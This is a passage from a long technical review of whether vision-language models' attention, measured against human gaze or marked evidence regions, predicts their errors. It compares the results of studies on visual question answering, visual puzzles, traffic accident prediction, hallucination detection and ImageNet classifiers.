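A conversion from ordinary regression, $r \approx t/\sqrt{t^2+n}$, gives rough effect sizes. If each item counts once, the strongest text result ($t = -5.50$) corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09, which explains less than 1% of the variation in accuracy. The weakest ($t = -2.20$) corresponds to about 0.04. The image result for MCAN with grid features is larger, at 0.13, but still explains under 2%. The text effect is consistent across models but far too small to help spot individual errors.

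The choice of items may have made some of these effects look larger than they would in a random sample. Sood and colleagues picked questions that people find easy and machines find hard, then spread them evenly over a machine difficulty score. They computed that score by running MFB and MCAN, which they also tested, so the even spread widens the range of accuracy for those models in particular. MFB and the two versions of MCAN also had the three strongest text results.

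Human mistakes may also complicate the comparison. On about a fifth of the items, most participants gave an answer that none of the benchmark's annotators had given. Some of these questions are probably ambiguous, and some participants may have looked in the wrong place. Models would tend to score badly on such items, and their attention would be compared with gaze that doesn't reliably indicate where the answer is. The regression also doesn't control for the type of question, although counting objects is usually harder than naming a sport.

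The table shows that image alignment can predict which items a model answers correctly without predicting which models are more accurate. MCAN with grid features is the most accurate model and has the lowest image alignment, yet it also has the strongest link between image alignment and accuracy across items. Text alignment doesn't track accuracy across these models either. It is slightly negative for both versions of MCAN, so their ranking of the words is almost unrelated to how long people look at them, yet both are more accurate than Pythia and MFB, whose text alignment is much higher.

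Sood and colleagues conclude that making models' attention to text more human-like will improve their performance. A regression on existing models can't show that, because whatever makes a question easy could raise both alignment and accuracy.

### People's errors and models' errors

Attention may also be related to people's errors. In *Attention in Reasoning*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) studied this by separating people's right answers from their wrong ones. Twenty participants wore a headset with a built-in eye tracker. They read a question, saw the picture for three seconds and then answered. The resulting dataset, AiR-D, has 1,422 questions about 987 cluttered pictures, whose relevant objects fill at most 4% of the image. Participants answered correctly 78% of the time, and 934 questions received both right and wrong answers.

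Chen and colleagues compared attention with the image regions needed to answer a question, instead of with gaze. Each question comes with the steps for answering it, such as finding the girl in jeans and then the bag to her left, and each step has boxes around the relevant objects. They scored attention maps much as in NSS, but averaged the values inside the boxes instead of at fixations. A score of 0 means the boxes get no more attention than the rest of the picture.

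People who answered correctly scored higher than people who answered wrongly on all eight kinds of step. They scored 4.17 against 2.03 when the step was to read off an attribute such as a colour, and 2.72 against 1.86 when it was to compare objects. Both groups made about ten fixations per picture and had almost the same centre bias, so neither factor explains the gap. But the gap is probably somewhat exaggerated. There were fewer wrong answers, so their maps contain fewer fixations, and sparse maps tend to score lower on this scale. The maps for right answers also include the easy questions that everyone got right.

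For models, Chen and colleagues correlated the same attention score with how strongly the model favoured the correct answer. The results here cover two versions of UpDown, an older question-answering model. One version attends to detected objects and the other to cells of a grid.

| Reasoning step | People | Model, objects | Model, grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare attributes | 0.329 | 0.217 | 0.237 |
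| Read off an attribute | 0.282 | 0.331 | −0.017 |
| Check an attribute | 0.270 | 0.121 | 0.066 |
| Relate two objects | 0.210 | 0.058 | −0.170 |
| Combine with "and" | 0.205 | 0.167 | 0.177 |
| Combine with "or" | 0.176 | 0.059 | 0.082 |
| Find a kind of object | 0.134 | 0.003 | −0.084 |
| Narrow down by attribute | 0.051 | −0.022 | −0.084 |

The object version's highest correlation between attention and performance is 0.331, which accounts for 11% of the variation in performance. Its median correlation is 0.09, which accounts for less than 1%. The grid version has negative correlations for half of the steps, so on those steps it did slightly better when it attended less to the evidence. It attended little to the evidence overall, with attention scores between −0.11 and 0.73, but performed nearly as well as the object version on most kinds of step. On questions that compare attributes, for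 example, the two versions scored 0.520 and 0.547.

The object version had its best attention score (3.24) but its worst performance (0.287) on questions that involve identifying an attribute. Chen and colleagues suggest that it found the object but couldn't recognise the attribute. That is plausible, but performance may also be lower because these questions are open-ended, while many of the others need only a yes or no, which a model can guess correctly half the time.

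Chen and colleagues also compared the attention of pairs of models. In all six pairs, the two models' attention maps were most alike on questions that both got wrong (correlations of 0.53 to 0.70), less alike when both were right (0.44 to 0.61) and least alike when only one was right. People's gaze, by contrast, was more consistent when they were right. Chen and colleagues infer that the same eye-catching objects mislead different models. If so, some errors do come with misplaced attention, although the questions both models got wrong may also differ in type from those both got right.

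Individual cases show why the correlations are low. One model correctly answered a question about a bowl without attending to it, apparently because paper bowls are rare and the likelier material was a safe guess. Another, asked whether certain boys wore glasses, attended to different boys but was still right because none of them wore glasses. Other answers were wrong even though the model attended to the right place, as when it attended to a policeman but didn't recognise him as one.

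Chen and colleagues also replaced UpDown's attention with the correct evidence regions, and its accuracy rose by 8 points. UpDown answers only about half of such questions correctly, so most of its errors remained. (It might have gained more if it had been trained with such maps.)

### Attention to the correct option

*Mind's Eye* (Sinha, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) tested VLMs on 800 visual puzzles modelled on intelligence tests, with tasks such as mentally rotating a shape or predicting how folded paper will look. People solved about 80% of the puzzles, while the best of the 18 models, Gemini 2.5, averaged about 33% over the eight tasks.

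For 200 of the puzzles, Sinha and colleagues measured how much of the model's attention fell on the correct answer option while the model wrote out its reasoning. They used the last layer and averaged over heads. This share correlated with being right at $r = 0.34$, so it accounts for about 12% of the variation between right and wrong answers ($0.34^2 \approx 0.12$). After a correction for attention sinks in the background, the correlation rose to 0.41, which accounts for about 17% of the variation.

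The share of attention on the correct option overlaps between right and wrong answers. It averaged 24% when the model was right and 17% when it was wrong, with standard deviations of 8 and 7 points. If the shares are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen right answer has a higher share than a randomly chosen wrong one about 70 to 75% of the time. Sinha and colleagues describe attention to the correct option as "necessary but not sufficient". The overlap supports "not sufficient" but not "necessary", because the model must have solved many puzzles while giving the correct option no more attention than it typically did when it failed.

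They also report that accuracy was only 35.7% even in the quarter of puzzles where the correct option got the most attention. That figure conflicts with the study's other numbers, which weakens it as evidence that well-placed attention isn't enough. The study counts 87 right answers out of 200, or 43.5%, so the quarter with the most attention would have been less accurate than average, which is very hard to reconcile with a positive correlation. Also, a quarter of 200 is 50, and no whole number of right answers out of 50 gives 35.7%. The total of 87 may be wrong. Researchers can extract attention weights only from open models, and the best open model in the study averaged about 29% on the whole benchmark. If overall accuracy on the 200 puzzles was also close to 29%, then 35.7% in the top quarter would be above average, as a positive correlation implies.

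The comparison doesn't include human gaze data. Someone solving a paper-folding puzzle has to study the folding sequence and compare several options before choosing one, so a human attention map would cover much more than the correct option. A model could therefore match human gaze closely while giving the correct option only a modest share of its attention.

When the model was wrong, the option it chose got 18% of its attention and the correct one 17%, a difference that wasn't significant. This suggests that the correlation isn't just a trivial result of attention following the option the model is about to choose. The model seems to have spread its attention over the options when it failed, which looks more like uncertainty than like focusing on the wrong place. How sharply a model focuses may therefore be a useful warning sign in its own right. The result also complicates the conclusion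 that models attend to the right places but can't reason about what is there, because the model's attention didn't single out the correct option on the puzzles it got wrong.

### The right place and the wrong answer

Liu and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that recent VLMs often attend to the part of an image that supports the answer and still fail. They used VisualCoT, a dataset in which people have marked that region for each answer, and measured how much attention each layer gave to image patches inside and outside it, separately for right and wrong answers.

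In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the early layers attend mostly to the question. The first layer spreads its image attention almost evenly, and the next several give the image little weight. From about layer 16 to layer 26, attention concentrates on a few patches, which usually lie in the marked region. This also happens when the answer is wrong. The wrong answers included claims that the question couldn't be answered although the evidence was there, mentions of things that weren't in the picture, and partial answers.

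This does not refute the item-level claim, because it compares the evidence region with the rest of the image on wrong answers, whereas the claim compares wrong answers with right ones. Suppose deep layers give each evidence patch five times the weight of other patches when the model is right and three times the weight when it is wrong. The model would still attend to the evidence when it erred, but lower attention to the evidence would still predict errors. An average over wrong answers can also hide a split between errors where the model attended well to the evidence and errors where it missed the evidence entirely.

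The result rules out the simplest explanation of errors, that models never attend to the evidence. Liu and colleagues discuss two other causes, drawing mainly on earlier research.

One is that a typical VLM joins a large language model to a much smaller image encoder, so what the language model learned from text can outweigh what is in the picture. As the answer gets longer, the model may also rely more on its own words and less on the image. In one of their examples, the model read the brand name "Logitech" and answered with "nano receiver", a phrase that wasn't visible but probably appeared near the brand name in its training data.

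The other explanation is that models underuse evidence they have been given. Language models often ignore relevant facts in documents supplied with a question, especially when the documents contain a lot of irrelevant material. A cluttered image may cause the same problem. In support of this, Liu and colleagues found that answers improved when they darkened the parts of the image that the model's deep layers had ignored.

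*Vision Language Models are Biased* provides more direct evidence for the first cause. Its images include animals with an extra leg, a four-striped Adidas logo and chessboards with a piece missing. Five leading models from 2025 answered every question about the unaltered versions correctly. On the altered images, they averaged 17% accuracy on counting questions, and 76% of their answers were those expected from memory, such as four legs for a five-legged puma.

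Writing the subject's name at the top of the image lowered accuracy by 4.5 points, although the name contains no information about the count. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 points, to 38%. Both results suggest that the models recognise a familiar subject and then answer from memory.

As mentioned earlier, Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended to the relevant details of three-legged animals, but that can't show whether it registered the extra leg. A separate experiment in the same study, on LLaVA-OneVision, comes closer to showing whether a model registers such details. The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to tell four-legged from five-legged mammals using only the model's internal activity at a given stage.

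| Source of the answer | Animals, 4 or 5 legs | Plain shapes, 4 or 5 rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the image encoder | 95.3% | 99.4% |
| Probe after conversion for the language model | 91.2% | 98.4% |
| Probe on the language model's last layer | 89.1% | 100.0% |
| The model's own answer | 49.7% | 65.5% |

The model said "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals, even though a probe could recover the right count from its last layer 89% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The probe result shows that the information is present, but not that the model can use it. The model did better on rectangles, which have no usual number to remember, but its score was still poor. This suggests that memory isn't the whole problem and that the model is also bad at turning such information into a count.

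No one recorded human gaze on these pictures. People counting legs would presumably look at the legs. If so, a model that attends to the legs and answers "four" would match human attention but still be wrong, and a warning system based on attention mismatch would miss the error.

### Predicting traffic accidents

In driving, both the timing and the location of attention matter. For *Mind the Gap*, Ryu and Wallraven (2026) took 100 traffic videos, half of which ended in an accident, and cut five overlapping two-second clips from the last few seconds of each. An eye tracker recorded the gaze of 30 licensed drivers as they watched the clips and predicted whether an accident was about to happen. The drivers' F1 score rose from 0.46 on the earliest clips to 0.88 on the latest. The best model without extra guidance reached 0.62.

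Ryu and Wallraven made the model's attention maps with gradient × input and compared them with human gaze across seven categories: vehicles, people, road surfaces, buildings, signs and lights, vegetation, and sky. For each clip, they ranked the categories by attention, once for the model and once for people, and measured the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's τ. They then compared τ between clips on which the model was more accurate and clips on which it was less accurate.

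This comparison covered six conditions, combining two kinds of video (accident and normal) with three versions of the task. In one version the model got no guidance, in another the prompt specified what to attend to, and in the third the video emphasised the places where people had looked. The difference was significant only for normal videos with guidance in the prompt, where agreement averaged 0.48 on the 208 more accurate clips and 0.36 on the 42 less accurate ones ($p < 0.01$).

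If there were no real differences, six independent tests would still produce at least one result at that level about 6% of the time. The clips also aren't independent, because five come from each video and neighbouring clips share a second of footage. On normal videos the right answer is always "no accident", so a model that usually predicts no accident will look accurate whatever it attends to. This one result therefore only weakly supports the claim.

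The five null results are also only weak evidence against a link between attention mismatch and errors. The rankings cover just seven categories, so a driver and a model could both rank vehicles first while one attends to a car about to pull out and the other to the parked cars beside it. The early clips add errors that have little to do with attention, because often nothing in them yet indicates an accident, and even people did badly on them.

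An earlier virtual-reality study from the same group, *Seeing What Matters* (2025), reports a trend that runs against the claim. As the accident approached, the models' predictions became more accurate while their attention agreed less with human attention. People shifted their gaze to the important parts of the scene, but the models' attention changed little. The study compares different moments rather than right and wrong answers at the same moment, so accuracy may have risen simply because the signs of danger became clearer.

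Radiology would allow a better test, because the relevant region is often small and a confirmed diagnosis can show whether the model or the radiologist was right. Researchers could compare how closely a model's attention matches radiologists' gaze on abnormalities it detects and on abnormalities of similar size and visibility that it misses. The X-ray study by Sadanandan and Behzadan doesn't provide this test, because it used boxes drawn by radiologists instead of their gaze.

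### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement may come from changes in how models work. In the older question-answering models, attention sets how much each image region contributes to a summary, and the model answers from that summary. If the relevant object gets little weight, much of the information about it is lost. A recent VLM passes the image through dozens of layers with many heads each, so information missed by one head can still reach the answer through another. Misplaced attention should therefore do more damage in the older models. But the correlations are weak even in those models, so this can only be part of the explanation.

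Whether a model appears to attend to the relevant part of an image can depend on which layers are measured. Liu and colleagues measured how well attention in different layers identifies the marked evidence, using questions that mostly involve reading text in images. The figures below give the chance that a random patch from the evidence region has more attention weight than a random patch from elsewhere, so 50% is chance level. The last column uses the 10% of layers that best matched the evidence on a small set of examples, with stray high values removed.

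| Model | First half of layers | All layers | Second half of layers | Best-matching layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 7B | 68.2% | 75.9% | 78.0% | 83.6% |
| Qwen 7B | 59.4% | 68.5% | 79.5% | 85.2% |
| Qwen 32B | 51.3% | 57.0% | 67.6% | 79.1% |
| Gemma 27B | 55.4% | 61.8% | 68.1% | 81.2% |

A researcher who averaged all the layers of Qwen 32B might conclude that the model barely attends to the evidence, while one who used the best-matching layers might conclude that it usually finds the evidence. Sinha and colleagues used only the last layer, which may be neither typical nor the best. Choosing layers because they match the evidence can also mislead, because those layers may highlight the evidence almost regardless of the model's answer and so hide a real difference between right and wrong answers.

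Human gaze also covers much more than the marked evidence. Chen and colleagues measured how much gaze depends on the question by comparing people who answered different questions about the same picture. These people's gaze maps had a rank correlation of 0.71 over the full three seconds. The correlation fell from 0.68 in the first second to 0.44 in the last, as people turned to the objects their own question was about. Much of a gaze map therefore reflects the picture rather than the question. A model can match that part without processing the question correctly, which may be one reason image alignment predicted accuracy so weakly in VQA-MHUG. Maps built only from the last second of viewing might predict errors better.

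Some of the conflicts have no obvious explanation. In VQA-MHUG, the model with grid features had by far the strongest link between image alignment and accuracy, and the same model with object boxes had none. In AiR-D, the object version of UpDown had the stronger link on some kinds of question, and the grid version often had none. The studies differed in their image features, questions and human references, and only a study that varied these one at a time could show which of them matters.

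## How well attention flags errors beside other signals

A statistically significant gap in attention alignment between right and wrong answers means only that the two groups probably differ on average. Judging whether alignment is useful for flagging errors also requires knowing how many errors it would catch, how many right answers it would flag by mistake, and whether a simpler signal would do better.

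### From a significant difference to a usable alarm

In this invented example, a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. Researchers then sort the answers by how closely the model's attention matched people's.

| Attention alignment | Wrong answers | Right answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90 | 210 | 30% |
| Medium | 70 | 290 | 19% |
| High | 40 | 300 | 12% |

An alarm flags every answer for which model attention aligns poorly with human attention. Of the 300 flagged answers, 30% are wrong, compared with 16% of the rest. A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a million samples, but 210 of the flagged answers are still right.

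Of the 300 answers the alarm flags, 90 are wrong, so its precision is 30%. Those 90 are 45% of the 200 wrong answers, which is its recall. Checking 300 answers at random would find about 60 errors, so checking the flagged answers finds about 30 more but still misses 110.

Both figures depend on where the researchers set the cut-off. AUROC summarises all possible cut-offs. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is guessing. The 200 wrong and 800 right answers form 160,000 pairs. In 74,100 of them the wrong answer has the lower alignment, and in 51,200 the two are in the same band, which counts as half:

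$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{74{,}100 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 51{,}200}{160{,}000} \approx 0.62$$

With only 100 answers in the same proportions, the p-value would be about 0.10, but the AUROC would still be 0.62.

Precision also falls as models make fewer errors. If the model erred on 5% of questions and the alarm flagged the same shares of wrong and right answers as before, only 8% of the answers it flagged would be wrong.

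If the scores followed bell curves, flagging 300 of the original 1,000 answers would catch about 110 errors at an AUROC of 0.725 and about 180 at 0.95.

### Sharp attention and right answers

Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, tested the common intuition that a VLM is more trustworthy when its attention is concentrated. They ran three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters (LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL) on 3,090 items. Of these, 1,000 were yes/no questions from the POPE benchmark about whether an object is in a picture, 2,000 were about counting and spatial relations, and 90 were open-ended.

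For each layer, the team averaged the attention weights over heads and answer tokens and rescaled them, so that each image patch $s$ had a share $m_s$ of the total. They then calculated the entropy of these shares:

$$H = -\sum_s m_s \log m_s$$

Entropy is low when a few patches receive most of the attention and high when attention is spread out. The other measure, fragmentation, is the number of separate clumps formed by the most-attended patches, minus one.

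Neither measure was related to correctness. The correlation was 0.001 for fragmentation and −0.012 for entropy, and the confidence intervals exclude anything stronger than about 0.05 in either direction. (It's unclear how the team pooled the models, since three models answering 3,090 questions would give 9,270 answers.)

A trained classifier might find patterns that these summaries miss. One classifier used 11 features of the attention maps to predict whether an answer was correct, and its accuracy was 52–55%. The team calls this near chance, which is true only if they balanced the right and wrong answers. LLaVA and PaliGemma were right 68% and 79% of the time, so without balancing, always predicting "right" would have been much more accurate than the classifier.

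A larger classifier trained on LLaVA's attention maps from all 32 layers (18,432 numbers per answer) reached an AUROC of 0.725 on POPE, so attention contains some information about errors. The team reports this test for only one model and one benchmark. If they split the data as they did for their other classifiers, this one was trained on about 600 answers, and more training data might well improve its score.

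None of these results test whether the model's attention agrees with people's. A model that attends sharply to a table when the question is about a chair can have the same attention entropy and fragmentation as one that attends sharply to the chair. The larger classifier could learn from where the attention fell, but it had no information about where people look or where the relevant object was. The results are evidence against using the sharpness of attention as a warning sign, but they don't show whether attention in the wrong place would be a better one.

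### Necessary but uninformative

The attended patches still affected the answers. When Mann and colleagues hid the 30% of patches with the most attention, accuracy fell by 8.2 points for LLaVA and 11.3 for PaliGemma. They don't report hiding random patches as a control, so some of the loss may come just from covering nearly a third of the picture.

Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts*, did include such a control in a related test. To help detect hallucinated objects, they measured how much masking image regions changed the probability of an answer. Masking the most-attended regions worked better than masking random, central or least-attended ones, which suggests that the attended regions matter in particular.

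Attention can be necessary for right answers without predicting which answers are right. Masking compares the same questions with and without the attended patches, whereas the correlation compares different questions. If a model's attention maps are equally sharp around the relevant object on all 100 questions and it answers 80 correctly, hiding the object might reduce that to 70. But the sharpness of the original maps can't separate the 80 right answers from the 20 wrong ones, because it is the same for all of them.

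Opposite effects on different kinds of question can also cancel each other out. In about 15% of a sample of 100 failures by LLaVA, attention was tightly focused on the relevant object. In one of these, the model attended only to a chair but answered "No" when asked whether there was a chair. About 22% of right answers had scattered attention, mostly on questions about the whole scene, such as whether it was a rainy day.

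Mann and colleagues argue that these cases explain the near-zero correlation, but the percentages aren't enough to show that. The study doesn't say how often attention was scattered when the answer was wrong. If that figure were 50%, scattered attention would be a useful warning sign despite the 22%. A mixture of question types also can't explain why entropy and fragmentation did no better than guessing on POPE alone, where every question asks whether an object is present. (The rainy-day question is odd for the same reason, since the team says the failures came from POPE.)

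Their proposed explanation is that LLaVA's attention map may be out of date by the time the model forms its answer, because the attention sharpens in layer 2 and then barely changes for about 28 layers. That pattern is hard to reconcile with *Seeing but Not Believing*, which found that the same model's attention settles on the evidence only from about layer 16.

### Confidence, repeated answers and hidden states

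Mann and colleagues compared attention with three other signals on POPE. Output confidence is the probability the model gives to its answer. Self-consistency is the share of ten sampled answers that agree with the most common one. A hidden-state probe uses the vector that one layer passes to the next to predict whether the answer is correct.

| Signal (AUROC on POPE) | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
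|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy and fragmentation of attention | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Output confidence | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Classifier over all attention layers | 0.725 | not reported | not reported |
| Self-consistency | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |
| Hidden-state probe | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |

Self-consistency had a correlation of 0.43 with correctness, and when all ten answers agreed, the model was right 90.8% of the time. This method requires no training but takes ten times as much computing. The probe takes almost no computing to run, but it requires labelled examples and access to the model's internals.

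The signals can differ on the same question. When asked to count the baseball players in an image of three, LLaVA answered "Four" with 92% confidence, although its attention formed three separate clumps. On such items, the model often switches between "Four" and "Three" across repeated samples, so self-consistency can flag an error that its confidence score does not.

The probe's scores call for some caution. The study reports an AUROC of 0.956 for a probe at the layer it recommends for LLaVA, which is the last one, but only 0.620 for a linear probe on LLaVA's last hidden state. It doesn't explain the difference.

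A second paper, *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026), reports the same correlations on the same 3,090 items. It describes the same project and is not a replication, since all seven people who wrote the first paper are among its nine authors and both papers link to the same code. The second paper also gives each model the same probe score, to three decimal places, on POPE and on the 90 open-ended questions. That is very unlikely to be right for two such different tests, and the first paper reports a score of 0.834 for PaliGemma on the open-ended questions, while the second reports 0.738.

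Separate work provides better support for hidden-state probes. *HALP* (2026) predicted hallucinations before the model had written anything. Its probes of the hidden state at the end of the prompt reached AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.94 for seven of eight VLMs, while features from the image tokens levelled off at around 0.70.

The poor result for confidence is more doubtful. Wen and colleagues tested the same LLaVA model on POPE using the entropy of its output probabilities, which is high when the model is undecided between words. They report an AUROC of 0.811, against 0.502 in the study by Mann and colleagues. The two teams may have used different POPE questions or counted errors differently, but a gap this large needs an explanation. Confidence also did well elsewhere in the first project. On the general benchmark VQAv2, PaliGemma's confidence scored 0.892 and its probe scored 0.795. Researchers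 who want to show that an attention signal is useful should still compare it with confidence.

### Better ways to use attention

Some detectors get more from attention than its sharpness. Wen and colleagues measured how much a model's attention over the image shifts from each layer to the next, using KL divergence. In Qwen2.5-VL, these shifts were larger in the middle layers when the model named an object that wasn't there. Their detector combines the shifts with the masking test described above. They compared it with two earlier attention-based detectors and with output entropy:

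| Signal (AUROC) | LLaVA, captions | LLaVA, POPE | Qwen2.5-VL, captions | Qwen2.5-VL, POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output entropy | 0.726 | 0.811 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| Share of attention on the image | 0.809 | 0.702 | 0.742 | 0.701 |
| Learned attention patterns | 0.818 | 0.607 | 0.720 | 0.747 |
| Layer-to-layer shifts plus masking | 0.874 | 0.814 | 0.826 | 0.825 |

On captions, all three attention-based detectors beat entropy. On POPE, the two earlier ones did worse than entropy and the combined detector barely beat it. This may be because a model writing a caption can start naming objects just because they usually go together, and attention can reveal this. *PAS* (2025) found that when a model invents an object, it tends to attend more to the words it has already written and less to the image.

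The combined detector also needs labelled training examples, and it loses accuracy on new data. When the team trained it on a different dataset and tested it on POPE, it scored 0.744 to 0.755 across three models, while output entropy scored 0.808 to 0.832 for the same models.

How researchers pool attention also affects how well it flags errors. On medical images, *MAGIC* (2026) detected hallucinations with AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.89 when it separated attention to the image from attention to the text, and 0.54 to 0.72 when it pooled all attention. Averaging over heads may be one reason the entropy and fragmentation measures showed no signal.

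### Predicting the kind of error

A signal that flags errors would be more useful if it also showed what went wrong. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) studied four open VLMs with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using 6,979 questions that require both recognising something and knowing a fact about it, such as where the actor in a photograph comes from.

The team sorted each model's answers with a series of tests. A model counted as recognising the subject if it answered yes to the right name and no to three wrong ones. If it recognised the subject but answered the question wrongly, the team asked again with the name included. A right answer meant that the model had stored the fact but hadn't retrieved it when given the picture without the name. The team also degraded pictures until the model no longer recognised the subject, to create failures caused by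 poor images.

They then trained classifiers to predict each outcome before the model answered. Their score, PR-AUC, summarises precision across levels of recall. Its chance level depends on how common the outcome is, so it needs comparing with the bottom row. These are averages over the four models, multiplied by 100:

| Signal | Was the subject recognised? | Was the image degraded or the subject unknown? | Was the answer right, once recognised? | Did naming the subject help? |
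|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 79.4 | 66.6 | 50.5 | 44.9 |
| Hidden states, end of prompt | 79.4 | 65.9 | 62.7 | 52.3 |
| Hidden state, end of image | 86.7 | 97.0 | 36.0 | 33.2 |
| Output confidence | 77.2 | 33.2 | 30.0 | 47.9 |
| Random | 74.5 | 31.4 | 29.6 | 49.8 |

Attention was somewhat predictive of whether the answer would be right, but less so than hidden states. Combining the two gave 55.3, worse than hidden states alone. No signal did much better than chance at separating facts the model didn't know from facts it failed to recall. The high result of 97.0 comes from artificially degraded images and may not hold for naturally poor ones.

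The attention features include only weights among the last few tokens of the prompt, so they don't show which parts of the picture the model attended to. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether misplaced visual attention could identify a failure to see.

Vo and colleagues also used the predictions to choose a remedy, such as repairing the image or supplying a fact, and this raised accuracy by 31 to 39 points. Much of that gain probably comes from the remedies themselves, since GPT-5 carried them out, including supplying the missing facts.

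### Agreement with people as an alarm

None of these detectors measures how closely a model's attention matches people's. Searches of recent preprints found no study that uses this agreement to flag errors on held-out items and compares how well it works with how well the model's confidence does. Such a study may exist, especially in medical journals, which the searches didn't cover.

An alarm based on the mismatch between model and human attention would need a human attention map for every new question, but a person who had studied the picture and the question could usually just answer it. A working alarm would therefore have to predict where people would look. The correlation of 0.34 that Sinha and colleagues found between attention to the correct option and answering correctly has a similar problem, because using it requires knowing which option is correct.

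Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *SIEVES*, come closest to this. They had VLMs zoom in on parts of an image before answering, then trained a smaller model, the selector, to judge how far to trust each answer. One of the selector's scores estimates whether the zoomed-in crops contain the evidence region. Its training labels came from marked boxes, some drawn by people and some taken from document layouts. Crops counted as correct if they covered at least 75% of the marked boxes on average. Once trained, the selector can estimate agreement with the evidence region in new images without marked boxes. However, the crops show where the model chose to zoom in, which may not be where its attention weights are highest.

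They tested the selector on five benchmarks it wasn't trained on. The score below is the error rate averaged over every possible cut-off, with answers ranked from most to least trusted, so lower is better. The answers come from a VLM called Pixel-Reasoner, and a random ranking would score about 41%.

| Basis for ranking the answers | Average error rate |
|---|---|
| The model's own confidence | 34.7% |
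| Estimated match with the evidence region | 33.0% |
| Estimated correctness | 28.1% |
| Both estimates | 27.4% |
| Both, plus whether the crops support the answer | 27.3% |

The estimated match between model and human attention flagged errors slightly better than the model's own confidence, but clearly worse than a selector trained directly on right and wrong answers. Adding the match to that selector helped a little. With answers from Gemini 3 Pro, the match alone scored 22.9%, much worse than the 16.2% for estimated correctness (lower is better). Combining the two gave 16.5%, which was no improvement on this score.

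A mismatch is a weak warning partly because models can often answer without the marked evidence. On one benchmark, Pixel-Reasoner's crops met the 75% standard for only 37% of answers, yet it answered 80.5% correctly. At least 43% of its answers were right even though the crops had missed the evidence region. *GLIMPSE* gives similar examples from attribution maps. In one, a model relied on a court's surface and lines while people looked at the players, so a check based on human attention would have flagged its answer even though it was correct.

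## Whether more accurate models look where people look

A model-level test measures whether models with higher average accuracy also have higher average attention alignment. It can help someone choose between models, but it can't show which of a model's answers are wrong.

In a test of whether more accurate models align better with human attention, each model counts as one observation, however many images it was shown. With five models, a rank correlation between accuracy and alignment is significant at the two-sided 5% level only if the two rankings match perfectly or are exact opposites. VQA-HAT compared two models and VQA-MHUG five, so neither could provide much evidence about models in general.

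Adding more models helps less than it seems to, because models usually differ in several ways at once. Suppose three convolutional networks have accuracies of 70%, 74% and 78% and alignments with human attention of 30%, 33% and 36%, while three transformers have accuracies of 80%, 83% and 86% and alignments of 15%, 18% and 21%. Within each family, the more accurate network is always better aligned, but across all six, the rank correlation between accuracy and alignment is −0.54.

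### ImageNet classifiers

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) compared 84 networks that name the object in photographs from ImageNet, a standard benchmark. The human attention maps came mainly from ClickMe, an online game covering 196,499 images. A player marks the parts of a picture that matter for recognising the object, and those parts appear on a blank canvas for a partner, who tries to identify the object.

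The team made the models' maps from gradients with respect to the pixels. For each image, they computed the rank correlation between the model's map and the human map. They then averaged the correlations and divided by 0.66, the agreement between two halves of the players. DenseNet121 had the highest score, 38% of human agreement, or a raw correlation of about 0.25. ConvNeXt was the most accurate network, at 85.8%, but its score was only 22%. BagNet33 had the same score with an accuracy of 63%.

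Fel and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and alignment. Their evidence is that the frontier, the highest alignment any network reached at each level of accuracy, falls beyond DenseNet121. But alignment doesn't drop with every gain in accuracy, since BagNet33 and ConvNeXt have equal alignment scores.

The decline probably isn't mainly caused by ClickMe's use of a neural network, VGG16, as the player's partner. Players may have learned to click on whatever helped that older convolutional network, but the team found a similar trade-off with 200 images from Clicktionary, a version of the game in which both players are people. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that the trade-off remains when the maps are shrunk by a factor of 16, so fine-grained noise in the gradients doesn't explain it either.

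Centre bias is harder to rule out. A single map, made by averaging all the ClickMe maps and used for every picture, matched individual human maps more closely than half of the 84 networks did. Some of the differences between networks may therefore reflect how strongly their maps favour the centre of the picture.

*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) extended the comparison to hundreds of networks from a public library. Alignment with the human ClickMe maps rose with accuracy up to a Wide ResNet50 trained to resist adversarial attacks (small changes to an image designed to fool a network), then fell steeply. That network's maps captured about half of the variation in the human maps. DenseNet121's 38% in the earlier study would correspond to about 14% on this measure. Part of the increase may come from the newer study's use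 of smoothed gradients. Adversarial training also tends to make gradient maps cleaner, which could help explain why this network aligned best.

The two studies share authors and human data, so the second is not an independent replication. Comparisons with recordings from monkeys provide some separate support because they don't rely on ClickMe, although they don't measure attention. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) reports that networks became worse at predicting activity in the inferotemporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects, as their ImageNet accuracy increased. Linsley and colleagues give the example of EVA-02, a 2023 network with better-than-human accuracy, which predicted this activity no better than MobileNetV3 from 2019.

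The decline may have happened because the best networks have surpassed people and found better features. However, only 1% of the networks that Linsley and colleagues tested were more accurate than people, and 30% were about as accurate. Fel and colleagues think it equally likely that networks exploit shortcuts in ImageNet, which are cues that accompany the right label but aren't part of the object. In one example, a transformer's map highlights watermarks and background. If the test photographs contain the same shortcuts as the training photographs, a network that uses them will score higher even though its attention matches people's less closely.

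### Shortcuts that accuracy hides

Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan (2024), in *Explanation Alignment*, show how this can happen. They score a network's map against an evidence region in two ways and average each over a dataset. The first is intersection over union (IoU). If $H$ is the evidence region and $S$ is the set of pixels the map marks as important,

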